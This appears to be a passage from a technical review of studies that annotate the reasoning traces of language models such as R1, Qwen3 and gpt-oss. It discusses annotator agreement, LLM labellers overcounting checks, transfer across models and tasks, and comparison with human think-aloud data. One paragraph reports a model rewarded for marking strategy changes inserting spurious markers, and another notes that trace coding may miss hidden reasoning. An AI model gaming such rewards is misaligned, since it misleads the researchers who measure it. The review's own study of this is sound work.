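GPT-4.1 at first labeled less than half of the paragraphs correctly, even though there are only three paragraph labels (General, Explore and Verify). It probably understood the paragraphs but lacked the researchers' conventions. Under the guidebook, once R1 starts a check, every paragraph of that check is Verify, including routine algebra and the final boxed answer. A reader who had not seen this rule could reasonably label the algebra General.

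Examples helped less than rules, especially for sentences. For Gemini 2.0, adding examples to the guidebook lowered paragraph accuracy from 0.723 to 0.697. Chen and colleagues found something similar with their 17 categories. After one round of automatic revision, written instructions gave more consistent labels than a prompt with retrieved examples. A few examples can show where two labels differ but are unlikely to cover every borderline case.

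The gain from the guidebook may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers seem to have refined it using some of the 38 test responses. Some of the difficult sentences it resolves may therefore have been in the test. The improvement in paragraph accuracy is too large for this to explain much of it.

### Why micro and macro kappa differ

Chen and colleagues report two kappas for the same labels, a micro kappa of 0.811 and a macro kappa of 0.594. A step in their scheme can have several labels, so each of the 17 categories is a separate yes-or-no decision. Micro kappa pools all these decisions. Macro kappa averages the kappas of the individual categories, so a category with ten examples counts as much as one with thousands.

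Suppose a person and a model label 1,000 steps with two categories. Each labels 400 steps as "deduction", and 360 of these are the same steps. Each labels 10 steps as "causal attribution" (working out why an attempt failed), and only 3 of these are the same.

| | Both yes | Person only | Model only | Both no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 360 | 40 | 40 | 560 | 0.83 |
| Causal attribution | 3 | 7 | 7 | 983 | 0.29 |
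| Pooled | 363 | 47 | 47 | 1,543 | 0.86 |

Kappa is 0.83 for deduction and 0.29 for causal attribution, so macro kappa, their average, is 0.56. Micro kappa is 0.86, which is higher than the kappa for deduction because pooling also gives the annotators credit for knowing that one category is common and the other rare. If the model became perfect at causal attribution, macro kappa would rise to 0.92 but micro kappa only to 0.88.

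The lower figure matters more for some of Chen and colleagues' conclusions. They report weaker agreement for several rare kinds of reflection, including causal attribution, and one of their main findings is that R1 seldom works out what went wrong. If Gemini often misses causal attribution, that finding partly reflects Gemini's labeling errors.

Chen and colleagues tried to address such worries by comparing the two sets of labels. For each of four categories, they used Gemini's labels to calculate the difference in frequency between correct and incorrect traces, and it fell within the range estimated from the experts' labels. But the experts had labelled only 30 mathematics traces, and all four ranges include zero, so their labels are also compatible with no difference. For hypothesis generation, for example, Gemini's labels give a difference of −0.041, and the experts' range runs from −0.048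 to +0.018.

### How a good annotator can overcount checks

An annotator can be right about most sentences and still give a misleading total. Li and colleagues published a confusion matrix for GPT-4.1, which shows how often it gave each label to sentences that people had labelled in a particular way. The following figures come from that matrix and are percentages of all test sentences:

| Human label | Sentences with this label | Those that GPT-4.1 called Verify |
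|---|---|---|
| Read | 12.2 | 0.5 |
| Analyze | 25.6 | 4.8 |
| Plan | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Implement | 21.8 | 3.2 |
| Explore | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| Verify | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| Monitor | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 99.8 (rounded) | 28.4 |

People labeled 20.3% of these sentences Verify. GPT-4.1 gave the same label to 91% of those sentences (18.5% of the total). It also labeled another 9.9% of the total Verify, mostly sentences that people had labeled Analyze or Implement. Using GPT-4.1's labels would therefore put the share of checks at 28.4%, which is 40% higher than with the human labels.

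One likely reason is that calculations often occur inside checks. In the taxi trace, "6 × 2 + 3 = 15" is an Implement sentence in a Verify paragraph, and an annotator who focused more on the paragraph's purpose than on the sentence would label it Verify.

The error also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-4.1 labels about 91% of real checks as Verify, along with about 12.5% of everything else. If v is the true share of checks, the share it reports is roughly

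0.91v + 0.125(1 − v).

GPT-4.1 would label 12.5% of a model's sentences as checks even if the model never checked anything. If one model checked in 10% of its sentences and another in 20%, GPT-4.1 would label about 20% and 28% as checks, so the second model would appear to check 40% more often instead of twice as often. Two models that checked equally often could also appear to differ, because GPT-4.1 mislabeled 19% of Analyze sentences as checks but only 4% of Read sentences. A model that did more analysis would therefore seem to check more.

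In principle, a researcher could correct for this by solving the formula for v. The correction would be safe only if GPT-4.1 made the same errors everywhere, and it does not. In the ThinkARM study, with harder problems, a revised guidebook and no paragraph labels, GPT-4.1 undercounted checks. People labelled 14.7% of the sentences Verify, and the four candidate annotators produced these totals:

| Annotator | Verify share | Kappa with people |
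|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0% | 0.829 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.0% | 0.827 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.6% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.1% | 0.760 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 have almost the same kappa, yet GPT-5 reports nearly half as many checks again. Conversely, an annotator with a lower kappa can give a better total if its errors cancel out. BERT, a much smaller language model that Li and colleagues trained on 70% of the SAT labels, had a kappa of only 0.671. But it labelled 19.4% of its test sentences Verify, close to the 18.4% that people gave that label. (The human share differs from the 20.3% above, so the two published matrices evidently don't cover exactly the same sentences.)

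Li and colleagues chose GPT-5 to label the full ThinkARM dataset, and it overcounts checks only slightly. Its larger error was labelling 225 Analyze sentences as Implement. As a result, it put Analyze at 14.3% of the hand-labelled sentences and Implement at 38.2%, while people put them at 18.0% and 34.2%. The researchers note that the 225 cases are only about 3% of the data and consider the labels reliable enough for their analyses. That is reasonable for the broad order of the episodes, but less so for close comparisons, such as the finding that R1's responses are 36% Implement and 31% Analyze. Errors at this rate could reverse that order, although those shares count tokens rather than sentences, and GPT-5's error rate on R1 alone may be different.

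Studies that use a language model to measure how much another model verifies should therefore publish the human and machine totals side by side, as well as kappa. They also need to recheck the annotator when they change the problems, the guidebook or the model that wrote the traces.

### Which labels are hard

In the ThinkARM study, GPT-5 recognised 97% of Answer sentences and 95% of Implement, but only 75% of Plan, 73% of Analyze and 72% of Monitor. The most common error was labelling Analyze sentences as Implement for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Implement as Verify for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Verify as Analyze for GPT-4.1. In both studies of episodes, then, the difficulty is in separating analysis, calculation and checking, which together make up most of a mathematics trace.

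These labels are hard to assign because they depend on a sentence's purpose. A restatement of the question is easy to recognise, but a sum can be part of a solution or part of a check. The label can also depend on small differences in wording. Under the SAT guidebook, the inference that two lines must cross at (4, 1) is Analyze if R1 states it outright and Explore if R1 adds "right?" at the end. Apart from the false checks, GPT-4.1's most frequent error was labelling Analyze sentences as Explore.

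The same problem appears when judges label whole traces. Nyandwi and colleagues' judges agreed fairly well on whether a model expressed uncertainty (kappas of 0.71 to 0.79), which is usually visible in words such as "maybe". They agreed less on whether it tested hypotheses (0.51 to 0.59), and least on self-awareness (recognising what information it lacks) and some labels for how a response is organised. Agreement on confidence calibration, or whether a model's expressed certainty matches the strength of its reasoning, ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. The researchers gave one judge, GPT-4o, the correct answer along with each response. If the other judges had it too, some of their agreement on calibration may come from knowing the answer, since a confident response looks overconfident to anyone who knows it is wrong.

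In the study of formal and everyday reasoning, most disagreements were between "formal" and "mixed". In another case, one annotator chose "everyday" and the other chose "mixed" for a response about whether "you ought to recycle the bottle" implies "you ought to recycle the bottle or incinerate it at home". The response mentions the logical rule that P implies "P or Q", but rejects the conclusion because burning plastic is harmful.

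The revised scheme raised kappa to 0.48 for the reasoning model. It asked both annotators simpler questions, such as whether the trace contained explicit logical language, and the researchers worked out the overall label from the answers. The annotators had apparently seen many of the same features but disagreed about how to sum them up. Coders who face a hard label could often replace one broad judgment with several narrow ones.

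### A usable label is not yet a process

When annotators agree well on a label and their totals for it also match, other researchers can apply it, get similar results, and test whether it goes with correct answers or differs in frequency between models. They can do this even if the label doesn't name anything the model does internally.

Liang and colleagues trained a model distilled from R1 to mark its own changes of approach, and rewarded it for making more of them, up to a limit. This gave the model an incentive to insert markers where nothing had changed. Two annotators then reviewed the markers in 100 traces and judged whether each one introduced a new strategy or was only a break in style. Their agreement was 0.56 (presumably kappa), and after discussion they judged 83% of the markers to be genuine. In the other cases, the model mostly tried the same calculation again or repeated an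 earlier conclusion. Agreement was higher, at 0.74, when two annotators reviewed changes of approach that another language model had marked in existing traces.

Even the 83% figure reflects only judgments about the text. For example, annotators could see that the model had moved from arithmetic to algebra, but not whether the move affected its answer.

Nyandwi and colleagues looked for evidence outside the text by training simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The classifiers predicted several of GPT-4o's labels better than chance, so those labels correspond to something inside the model, which could be a process such as self-correction or only the model's representation of words like "wait".

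## Testing the schemes on other models and tasks

Researchers measured most of these levels of agreement on the same kinds of trace for which they had written their schemes. To find out whether a scheme describes reasoning models in general, they have to try it on others. "It generalizes" can then mean three different things:

- Annotators can apply the labels to the new traces and agree with one another.
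- The labels occur in similar proportions.
- The same patterns predict the same things, such as whether the answer is right.

Any of these can be true without the others. Annotators might agree perfectly on which of a new model's sentences are checks, yet find that checks make up 2% of its traces instead of 10%. Two models might also check equally often, but frequent checking could accompany right answers in one and wrong answers in the other.

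### The four stages in Qwen3 and gpt-oss

In their revised study, Marjanović and colleagues tested the four stages on two newer open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. One problem they used defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0).

Qwen3 restates the question, works out the three values (2, 5/3 and 1) and adds them to get 14/3. It then writes "Wait, is that right?", repeats the addition, recomputes all three values, and goes over everything once more before stopping. It reaches 14/3 four times, much as R1 reached 3 four times in the robe trace.

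On the MATH-500 problems, Qwen3 divided its tokens among the stages in roughly the same proportions as R1, using most of them for reconstruction. Its traces were longer, and the bloom cycle took up a somewhat larger share. Later cycles again tended to get shorter, with occasional small spikes.

If the annotator had the same instructions as before, it would have expected most of the four stages, so finding all four is weak evidence of similarity. The proportions are stronger evidence, because the instructions don't require most of a trace to be reconstruction.

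The study prints a gpt-oss response to the same problem, which consists of a one-line plan, a block of aligned equations, the words "Now add them" and a boxed 14/3. It contains no hesitation or rechecking. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss reasons very differently from R1 and lacks its reconstruction cycles.

The researchers may have coded gpt-oss's final answer instead of its reasoning trace, which the model writes separately, as R1 does. The printed response looks like a finished solution, with typeset equations and the box that the prompt asked for, and it lacks the tags that mark the trace in the Qwen3 example. R1's final answers are similarly short and tidy, so anyone who coded only those would conclude that R1 lacks reconstruction cycles too. The researchers call the gpt-oss text a reasoning chain but don't explain how they extracted it. The model outputs they released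 could settle the question if those include the complete gpt-oss responses. Until someone checks, the example is poor evidence that gpt-oss doesn't recheck its work.

A different task provides better evidence about gpt-oss's traces. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to turn puzzles and scheduling problems into programs and to leave the search for a solution to the program. They labelled the paragraphs in which a model worked on the solution anyway, by trying out values or ruling them out. The traces of gpt-oss averaged only 1,892 tokens, compared with 15,310 for Qwen3.8-27B and 26,572 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but about 30% of its tokens were in such paragraphs, compared with 25% and 23% for the other two. So gpt-oss does test and reject possibilities in its shorter traces, though the label doesn't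 show whether it also rechecks answers it has already reached.

### Episode shares in 15 models

Li and colleagues made the widest comparison of proportions in ThinkARM, giving the same 100 olympiad-level problems to 15 models. The table shows the share of tokens for four of the eight episode labels. The last column uses all eight labels and shows the percentage of a model's tokens that would need a different label for its shares to match R1's (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares).

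| Model | Average tokens | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify | Difference from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trace and answer** | | | | | | |
| R1 | 9,250 | 31% | 36% | 9% | 10% | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9,897 | 27% | 34% | 13% | 11% | 7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,831 | 26% | 36% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9,598 | 25% | 36% | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| QwQ-32B | 12,504 | 25% | 36% | 14% | 11% | 7% |
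| Phi-4-reasoning | 9,957 | 28% | 38% | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 12,931 | 26% | 37% | 12% | 11% | 6% |
| **Ordinary models** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 690 | 23% | 41% | 3% | 5% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,115 | 19% | 61% | 1% | 4% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 700 | 23% | 46% | 1% | 3% | 24% |
| Phi-4 | 1,316 | 16% | 64% | 0% | 4% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 2,649 | 13% | 66% | 1% | 3% | 34% |
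| **Answer only, trace hidden** | | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,290 | 28% | 52% | 0% | 7% | 17% |
| o1-mini | 563 | 23% | 42% | 1% | 4% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 1,027 | 32% | 35% | 1% | 5% | 15% |

The seven models with visible traces closely resemble one another and differ clearly from the ordinary models. Explore separates the two groups best, making up at least 9% of tokens in every visible-trace model and at most 3% in every ordinary one. Qwen3-32B appears in both groups because users can turn its reasoning on or off. Turning it on raises the model's share of Verify from 3% to 11%, so differences between companies or model sizes don't fully explain the contrast between the groups.

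Li and colleagues conclude from the distilled models that distillation passes on the structure of R1's reasoning as well as its answers. One reason to doubt this is that, by the measure in the last column, the models DeepSeek trained on R1's text are evidently no closer to R1 than other companies' models are. The three distilled models differ from R1 by 6% to 7%, while Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning differs by 5% and Qwen3 by 6%. The order of the models means little, because GPT-5 mislabelled about 14% of the sentences that people had also labelled.

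### Why hidden traces make a model look ordinary

Li and colleagues could code only the final answers of the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Flash, o1-mini and o3-mini, because the models' developers hide the traces. Explore accounts for 1% or less of that text. A model tries and drops ideas in its trace, then writes up only the approach that worked.

Li and colleagues confirmed this by comparing traces with answers from the same reasoning models. They looked for short sequences of labels whose presence best distinguished the two, using mutual information:

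I(X; G) = Σ p(x, g) log [ p(x, g) / (p(x) p(g)) ]

Here X is whether a sequence occurs in a text, and G is whether the text is a trace or an answer. The score is 0 if the sequence is equally common in traces and answers. The two highest-scoring sequences were Explore followed by Monitor, at 0.29, and Verify followed by Explore, at 0.28. Both sequences were typical of traces, while answers mostly moved forward without going back.

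Length probably inflates these scores, because a trace of several thousand tokens has many more chances to contain any given sequence than a short answer. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues compared shares, which avoids this problem, and also found far less checking in answers than in traces.

The table therefore doesn't show that o3-mini checks its work half as often as R1. Amonkar and colleagues left Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini out of their study for this reason. Nobody outside the companies that hide their traces can tell whether those traces look like R1's.

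### Easy problems set the models apart

The close match between R1 and Qwen3 disappears on easier questions. Li and colleagues also coded responses to 50 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Label | R1 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| Analyze | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Implement | 29.7% | 16.5% |
| Verify | 8.2% | 55.9% |
| Answer | 14.9% | 4.2% |
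| Plan, Explore and Monitor | 12.4% | 11.2% |

By the measure used above, the two models now differ by 50%, compared with 6% on the olympiad problems. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 checks more when the calculations are easy. Differences in habit may also be harder to see on hard problems, because any model needs a lot of analysis and calculation to solve them. A model can solve a grade-school problem in a few lines and then either stop or check its work.

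The exact figure of 55.9% is uncertain because a few very long traces could account for much of it in a sample of only 50 problems. GPT-5's accuracy on grade-school problems is also unknown, since the hand-labelled sentences came from olympiad problems. It may have labelled repeated calculations as Verify when under the guidebook they should be Implement. Such errors can't explain the whole gap, though, because the two labels together make up 72% of Qwen3's text and 38% of R1's.

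Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025), in *Cognitive Flow*, compared R1 with its own distilled models and also found the largest differences on easy problems. They used 748 mathematics questions at elementary, high-school and college level. At each level, DeepSeek-V3 read 1,000 steps from R1's traces and proposed a set of labels, such as "Calculation" and "Verification". Google's Gemma 3 used these labels to classify the steps of every model. One of the researchers labelled 150 steps by hand, and Gemma's labels agreed well with these (kappa 0.836).

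Matos and colleagues then built a transition matrix for each model, ignoring repeats of the same label, and compared it with R1's row by row. One of their measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ),

where p contains R1's probabilities of moving to each possible next label and q contains the other model's. Identical rows give 0. Suppose R1 follows a calculation with a check half the time and with a conclusion half the time, while a distilled model checks only 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. The researchers also used cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows with the same proportions and about 0.78 in this example.

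| Level | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary: divergence | 1.615 | 1.827 | 1.356 | 0.268 |
| Elementary: cosine similarity | 0.829 | 0.804 | 0.819 | 0.956 |
| High school: divergence | 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| High school: cosine similarity | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| College: divergence | 0.423 | 0.783 | 0.293 | 0.260 |
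| College: cosine similarity | 0.954 | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.956 |

All four models reasoned similarly to R1 on high-school questions. On elementary questions, QwQ remained similar to R1, but the distilled models moved between steps quite differently and spent about 20% less of their text on verification. Matos and colleagues argue that a model that imitates another's reasoning learns a fragile style, whereas QwQ acquired a more adaptable one through reinforcement learning.

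This is a lot to conclude from one comparison model. The distilled models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token, but QwQ ran at 0.6. QwQ and the 32B distilled model also differed in both training data and training methods. Comparisons between levels are less reliable than those within a level, because each level had its own set of labels.

The divergence is also very sensitive to rare moves. If R1 makes a move 10% of the time and another model makes it 0.01% of the time, that move alone adds 0.69 to the divergence. But the distilled models' cosine similarities also fell on the elementary questions, so the gap there is probably real.

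### Shared training data

DeepSeek trained the distilled models to imitate R1, so their resemblance to it shows that the training worked. They don't count as separate confirmations of the taxonomy, because a model developed independently might not go through the same steps.

The seven visible-trace models in ThinkARM come from only three developers. DeepSeek made R1 and the three distilled models, Alibaba made QwQ and Qwen3, and Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning. These groups may not be independent, because other developers may have trained on R1's outputs, and they rarely publish their full training data. Models can also resemble each other because they share a starting point. QwQ-32B and the 32B distilled model, for example, have the same architecture.

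Alibaba released an early version of QwQ in November 2024, two months before R1, so the plans, checks and changes of approach that Lee and colleagues found in its traces can't have come from R1's published outputs. This is the best evidence of independence from R1, and it supports the broad categories, though Alibaba and DeepSeek may both have drawn on similar human-written solutions.

Models that share data are also not always the most alike. On olympiad problems, the distilled models were no closer to R1 than Phi-4-reasoning was, and on elementary problems they were further from R1 than QwQ was. The similar proportions on hard mathematics may come more from the problems than from any common source.

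Later models may resemble one another less than the open models of 2025 do. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, tested seven families of frontier models on 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved, and found that reasoning efficiency and behaviour varied substantially between families.

### Do the same patterns predict the same things?

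Applying a taxonomy to other models and tasks is the hardest test of whether it generalizes, and the most important one for anyone who wants to use it for monitoring. Trace length is a simple example. Marjanović and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same AIME problems and found that R1's accuracy rose with trace length up to a point and then fell. Qwen3 and gpt-oss showed the same trend, though the gpt-oss result depends on whether the researchers measured its traces or its answers.

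Belkhiter and colleagues made models give their current best answer after every step of a trace. In traces that ended correctly, the right answer first appeared about a third of the way through on average. Steps labelled as restating the problem or recalling a definition were common before that point, then gave way to verification and final conclusions. The researchers found this shift in most of the models and datasets they examined.

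They then tracked the ratio

R = constructive steps / (constructive steps + evaluative steps),

where restatements and recalled definitions count as constructive, and verification and final conclusions as evaluative. If a trace so far contains four constructive steps and one evaluative step, R is 0.8. Five more evaluative steps reduce it to 0.4, which suggests that the model already has its answer. By stopping a model when R fell far enough, Belkhiter and colleagues saved 20% to 50% of the tokens on five standard benchmarks with comparable accuracy. On harder problems, they had to wait longer before stopping to avoid losing accuracy.

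This tests transfer because it uses the same four labels for every model. But the labels partly guarantee the result, since a model normally needs an answer before it can verify or announce one. The main analysis also covered a narrow range of models, as it relied on QwQ and two distilled versions of R1.

Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, included a model with a different history, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL, which its developers trained directly by reinforcement learning. They turned each trace into a graph of steps and dependencies, removed the text, and trained a neural network to predict from the graph whether the answer was right. On graduate-level science questions, its accuracy was:

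| Model | Prediction from length | Prediction from the graph |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 64.8% |

In all three models, then, the arrangement of the steps carries some information that length does not, but these figures don't establish that it is the same information in each. Many early branches could be a good sign in one model's traces and a bad sign in another's, and a network could learn either rule. The patterns would transfer in the strict sense only if a network trained on one model's graphs also worked on another's.

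One narrower pattern did recur in all three models. Steps that GPT-5 mini judged to contain an error were about 7% more likely than correct steps to appear before something they depended on.

### Other tasks

The choice of task can change the proportions of reasoning steps more than the choice of model. When Huang and colleagues moved from writing code to fixing bugs, for example, verification went from common to rare, even though they used the same models and codebook.

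Amonkar and colleagues compared two versions of each problem. In one, the model had to write a Python program that searched for the answer. In the other, it only had to state the constraints in a specialised language, and existing software did the searching. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss did more of the solving in their traces when they had to write the search themselves. On a task about planning meetings in several locations, the share of the trace spent on solving was 20 percentage points higher with Python.

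The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the shares and measured how much the explained variance fell when they removed each factor. It fell by 0.123 without the programming language, by 0.057 without the set of problems, and by 0.008 without the model that wrote the trace. Together, the three factors explained 27% of the variance, so individual traces differed much for other reasons. Even so, anyone who reports that a model "spends 10% of its reasoning on checks" should also report what it was working on.

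*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) studied a task whose answers a program can't check, unlike the tasks above. It used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Two raters judged whether each of 100 traces from reasoning models contained verification, and they agreed very well (kappa 0.90). Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled the rest, agreed with people less closely (0.75).

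Annotators can apply the label "verification" to moral reasoning, but it doesn't mean quite the same thing there as in mathematics. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use it for checking a verdict against the stated facts, reconsidering a first leaning, and weighing another interpretation. A mathematics annotator using Schoenfeld's episodes might label the last of these Explore or Analyze. A check in a mathematics trace can also expose a definite mistake, such as a wrong sum, whereas a moral dilemma may have no agreed answer to check against.

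To address this, the researchers also rated the quality of verification. It was strong if the model engaged with an objection that could have changed its verdict, and weak if the model only added a hedge. Agreement on these ratings was lower but still good, with a kappa of 0.77 between the raters and 0.66 between Gemini and people. The distinction would be useful in mathematics too.

### Traces that change or shrink

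Comparisons between models become unreliable if the model behind a name changes during a study. This happened to Amonkar and colleagues, who were using DeepSeek-V4-Flash through DeepSeek's online service when the company changed the model partway through their work. When they reran 20 of their earlier prompts with the same settings, the traces were four to five times shorter on every problem. They dropped their remaining DeepSeek runs to avoid mixing two models under one name, and they acknowledge that nobody can reproduce the earlier runs exactly. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading a model's weights, if they have the hardware to run it.

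A shorter trace may also have a different balance of steps. Li and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with three versions that other researchers had trained to reason more briefly:

| Version | Average tokens | Analyze | Verify | Verify tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,897 | 26.9% | 11.4% | 1,131 |
| Arora and Zanette's method | 5,312 | 28.3% | 9.9% | 528 |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 20.8% | 8.4% | 339 |
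| L1 | 2,437 | 18.3% | 7.0% | 170 |

L1 shortened the whole response by 75% but verification by 85%. Arora and Zanette's method and the one in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* came much closer to shortening every part equally. As developers train models to write less, the labels in a taxonomy based on the long traces of 2025 may therefore still apply, but the typical share of a trace that each label covers may change.

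If a model no longer writes "let me double-check", coding its traces can't show whether it has stopped checking or does an equivalent computation without writing it out. This difference matters a lot for safety monitoring.

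## Comparing the traces with people thinking aloud

Several of the studies above call R1's reasoning human-like without comparing it with people's reasoning. Marjanović and colleagues did compare R1 with published accounts of human problem solving, and they tested it on sentences that people misread. A much larger study, revised in November 2026, compares model traces with transcripts of 236 people thinking aloud about the same problems.

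### R1 and the textbook problem solver

Marjanović and colleagues compiled six stages of human problem solving from the psychological literature. People define the problem, may give a quick first response, plan, carry out the plan while monitoring their progress, reconstruct their approach if it fails, and verify the solution. R1, by contrast, rarely offers a quick guess, and it plans as it goes instead of planning first. It checks its work during reconstruction, so its final decision usually adds only a remark about confidence. The researchers doubt that such remarks reflect real monitoring.

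This compares R1 with an idealised problem solver, a standard many real people would also fall short of. In Schoenfeld's recordings, for example, a pair of students stuck with one failing approach for twenty minutes.

The sentence experiments compared R1 with human readers on garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misread at first. In "While the boy washed the dog barked", most people first think the boy washed the dog. R1 answered comprehension questions about these sentences and about closely matched controls that lack the misleading structure. Its traces were slightly but significantly longer for the garden-path sentences, and they tended to be longer for questions that people had found harder.

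A second set used comparative illusions, such as "More girls graduated last year than John did", which sound fine until one tries to work out what is being compared. The controls were ordinary sentences, made in this example by replacing "John" with "boys". Traces for the illusions were on average more than 1,000 tokens longer than those for the controls.

The control sentences are the main reason to doubt that R1 processes sentences as people do. Its traces for them were most often around 1,000 tokens long, with a second cluster near 3,000. In one garden-path control, R1 went back and forth over whether a verb was transitive, which English speakers settle without grammatical terms. R1 ranked the sentences by difficulty much as people do, but it handled even the easy ones quite differently. The similar ranking is also weak evidence of a shared process, because a garden-path sentence has two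 candidate readings and any procedure that considers both will tend to take longer.

R1 also did calculations in cases where people would probably rely on intuition. When the researchers asked it to draw successive frames of one pool ball hitting another, it worked through equations for the velocities. The equations were usually correct, but the drawings were mostly wrong.

### What a think-aloud transcript measures

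A direct comparison needs transcripts of people thinking aloud, but talking might change how they think, and they may leave some thoughts out.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the first possibility with the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. They asked 640 people to think aloud and gave another 60 no such instruction. The people thinking aloud solved 49% of their problems, and the others solved 53% of the same problems, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those thinking aloud also took longer, averaging 125 seconds against 118. But the same problems tended to be hard for both groups. Success rates on individual problems correlated at 0.79 between the groups, close to the 0.83 correlation between two halves of the think-aloud group. Talking therefore seems to slow people down without much changing how they reason.

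Thoughts that people leave unspoken are harder to measure. The researchers discarded 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the game, even though software had reminded quiet participants to speak. Among people who failed a problem that only division could solve, 47% had transcripts that showed no attempt at division, though some of them may have considered it silently.

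Coding the transcripts loses more information, because Wurgaft and colleagues turned each one into a graph of the numbers a person had reached and the operations that led to them. This graph could not represent a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here". One result also depended on which language model did the coding. According to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding, people who set themselves exactly one subgoal, such as making 12, solved 65% of problems, while those who set none solved 53%. With two other language models as coders, such patterns were weaker or not significant. Claude made fewer detectable errors, so its coding is more credible, but the finding still needs checking against more human coding.

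### The 28 cognitive elements

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from research on human cognition. (A different team applied Schoenfeld's episodes.) The elements fall into four groups, illustrated here with an example adapted from the paper, in which a child builds a toy spaceship.

| Group | Elements | One example |
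|---|---|---|
| Reasoning invariants: properties that sound reasoning should always have | 4 | Logical coherence: the child's plans do not contradict one another |
| Meta-cognitive controls: managing one's own reasoning | 5 | Goal management: the child gives up on wheels and finishes the rest |
| Representations: ways of organising knowledge and steps | 7 | Hierarchical organisation: the ship consists of a body, wings and a cockpit |
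| Operations: what the reasoner does with those representations | 12 | Backward chaining: the wings must be stable, so which pieces would reinforce them? |

The scheme separates two kinds of checking that most of the others combine. Verification checks a particular step or conclusion, such as whether two pieces connect. Evaluation, one of the controls, checks whether the whole approach is working.

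The revised study covers about 192,000 traces from 18 models. Most come from 16 text models, including R1, each answering the same 10,612 questions. The 18,000 traces about images came from an existing collection. Other models helped write some of these, so not every trace is a single model's raw reasoning.

GPT-4.1 labelled the traces. For each element, it marked the passages where the element occurred and scored the trace 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). The researchers refined its instructions by comparing its output with two people's scores for a pilot set of human transcripts, but they don't report how closely its final labels agree with people's. This is a serious gap, because GPT-4.1 miscounted checks in both studies of Schoenfeld's episodes. It may also make different errors on rambling speech than on a model's written prose.

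### How the study represents order

Li and colleagues turned each trace into a graph whose nodes are elements and whose links are of three types. In the taxi trace from an earlier section, for example, R1-style reasoning works forward to the answer of 6 and then checks it, which gives a "next" link from forward chaining to verification. The check includes a fresh calculation, so verification also "contains" forward chaining. Two elements are "parallel" if they occupy almost the same stretch of text, which in the first version of the study meant that their start and end positions differed by less than 20 characters in total.

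To see which elements and links go with correct answers, the researchers used normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(b, c) = ln[ p(b, c) / (p(b) p(c)) ] / (−ln p(b, c))

Here b is the presence of an element or link and c is a correct answer. Suppose 50 of 100 traces are correct, 40 contain verification, and 30 of those 40 are correct. Then p(b, c) is 0.3, whereas it would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if verification and correctness were independent. The score is ln 1.5 / (−ln 0.3), or about 0.34. A score of 0 means no association, and a score of 1 means a perfect association. An element that occurs in every trace scores 0, even if it is important.

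The researchers then built two paths of up to seven elements for each type of problem. The "typical" path starts with the element that most often comes first, then follows the most frequent link at each step. The "successful" path starts with the opening element most strongly associated with correct answers, then follows the link with the highest NPMI at each step.

### Which elements people and models share

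For the human comparison, Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems that require no expertise. Ten are story problems with a definite answer, ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are case analyses, in which the goals are unclear and several parties' interests matter. Participants recruited online produced 1,346 usable transcripts, and 15 models produced 450 traces by answering each problem once. The 15 included six models distilled from R1, but not R1 itself. On the larger set of questions, the order of the elements by frequency was almost the same across models (a correlation of 0.92), so R1's traces might well have looked similar, but this is untested.

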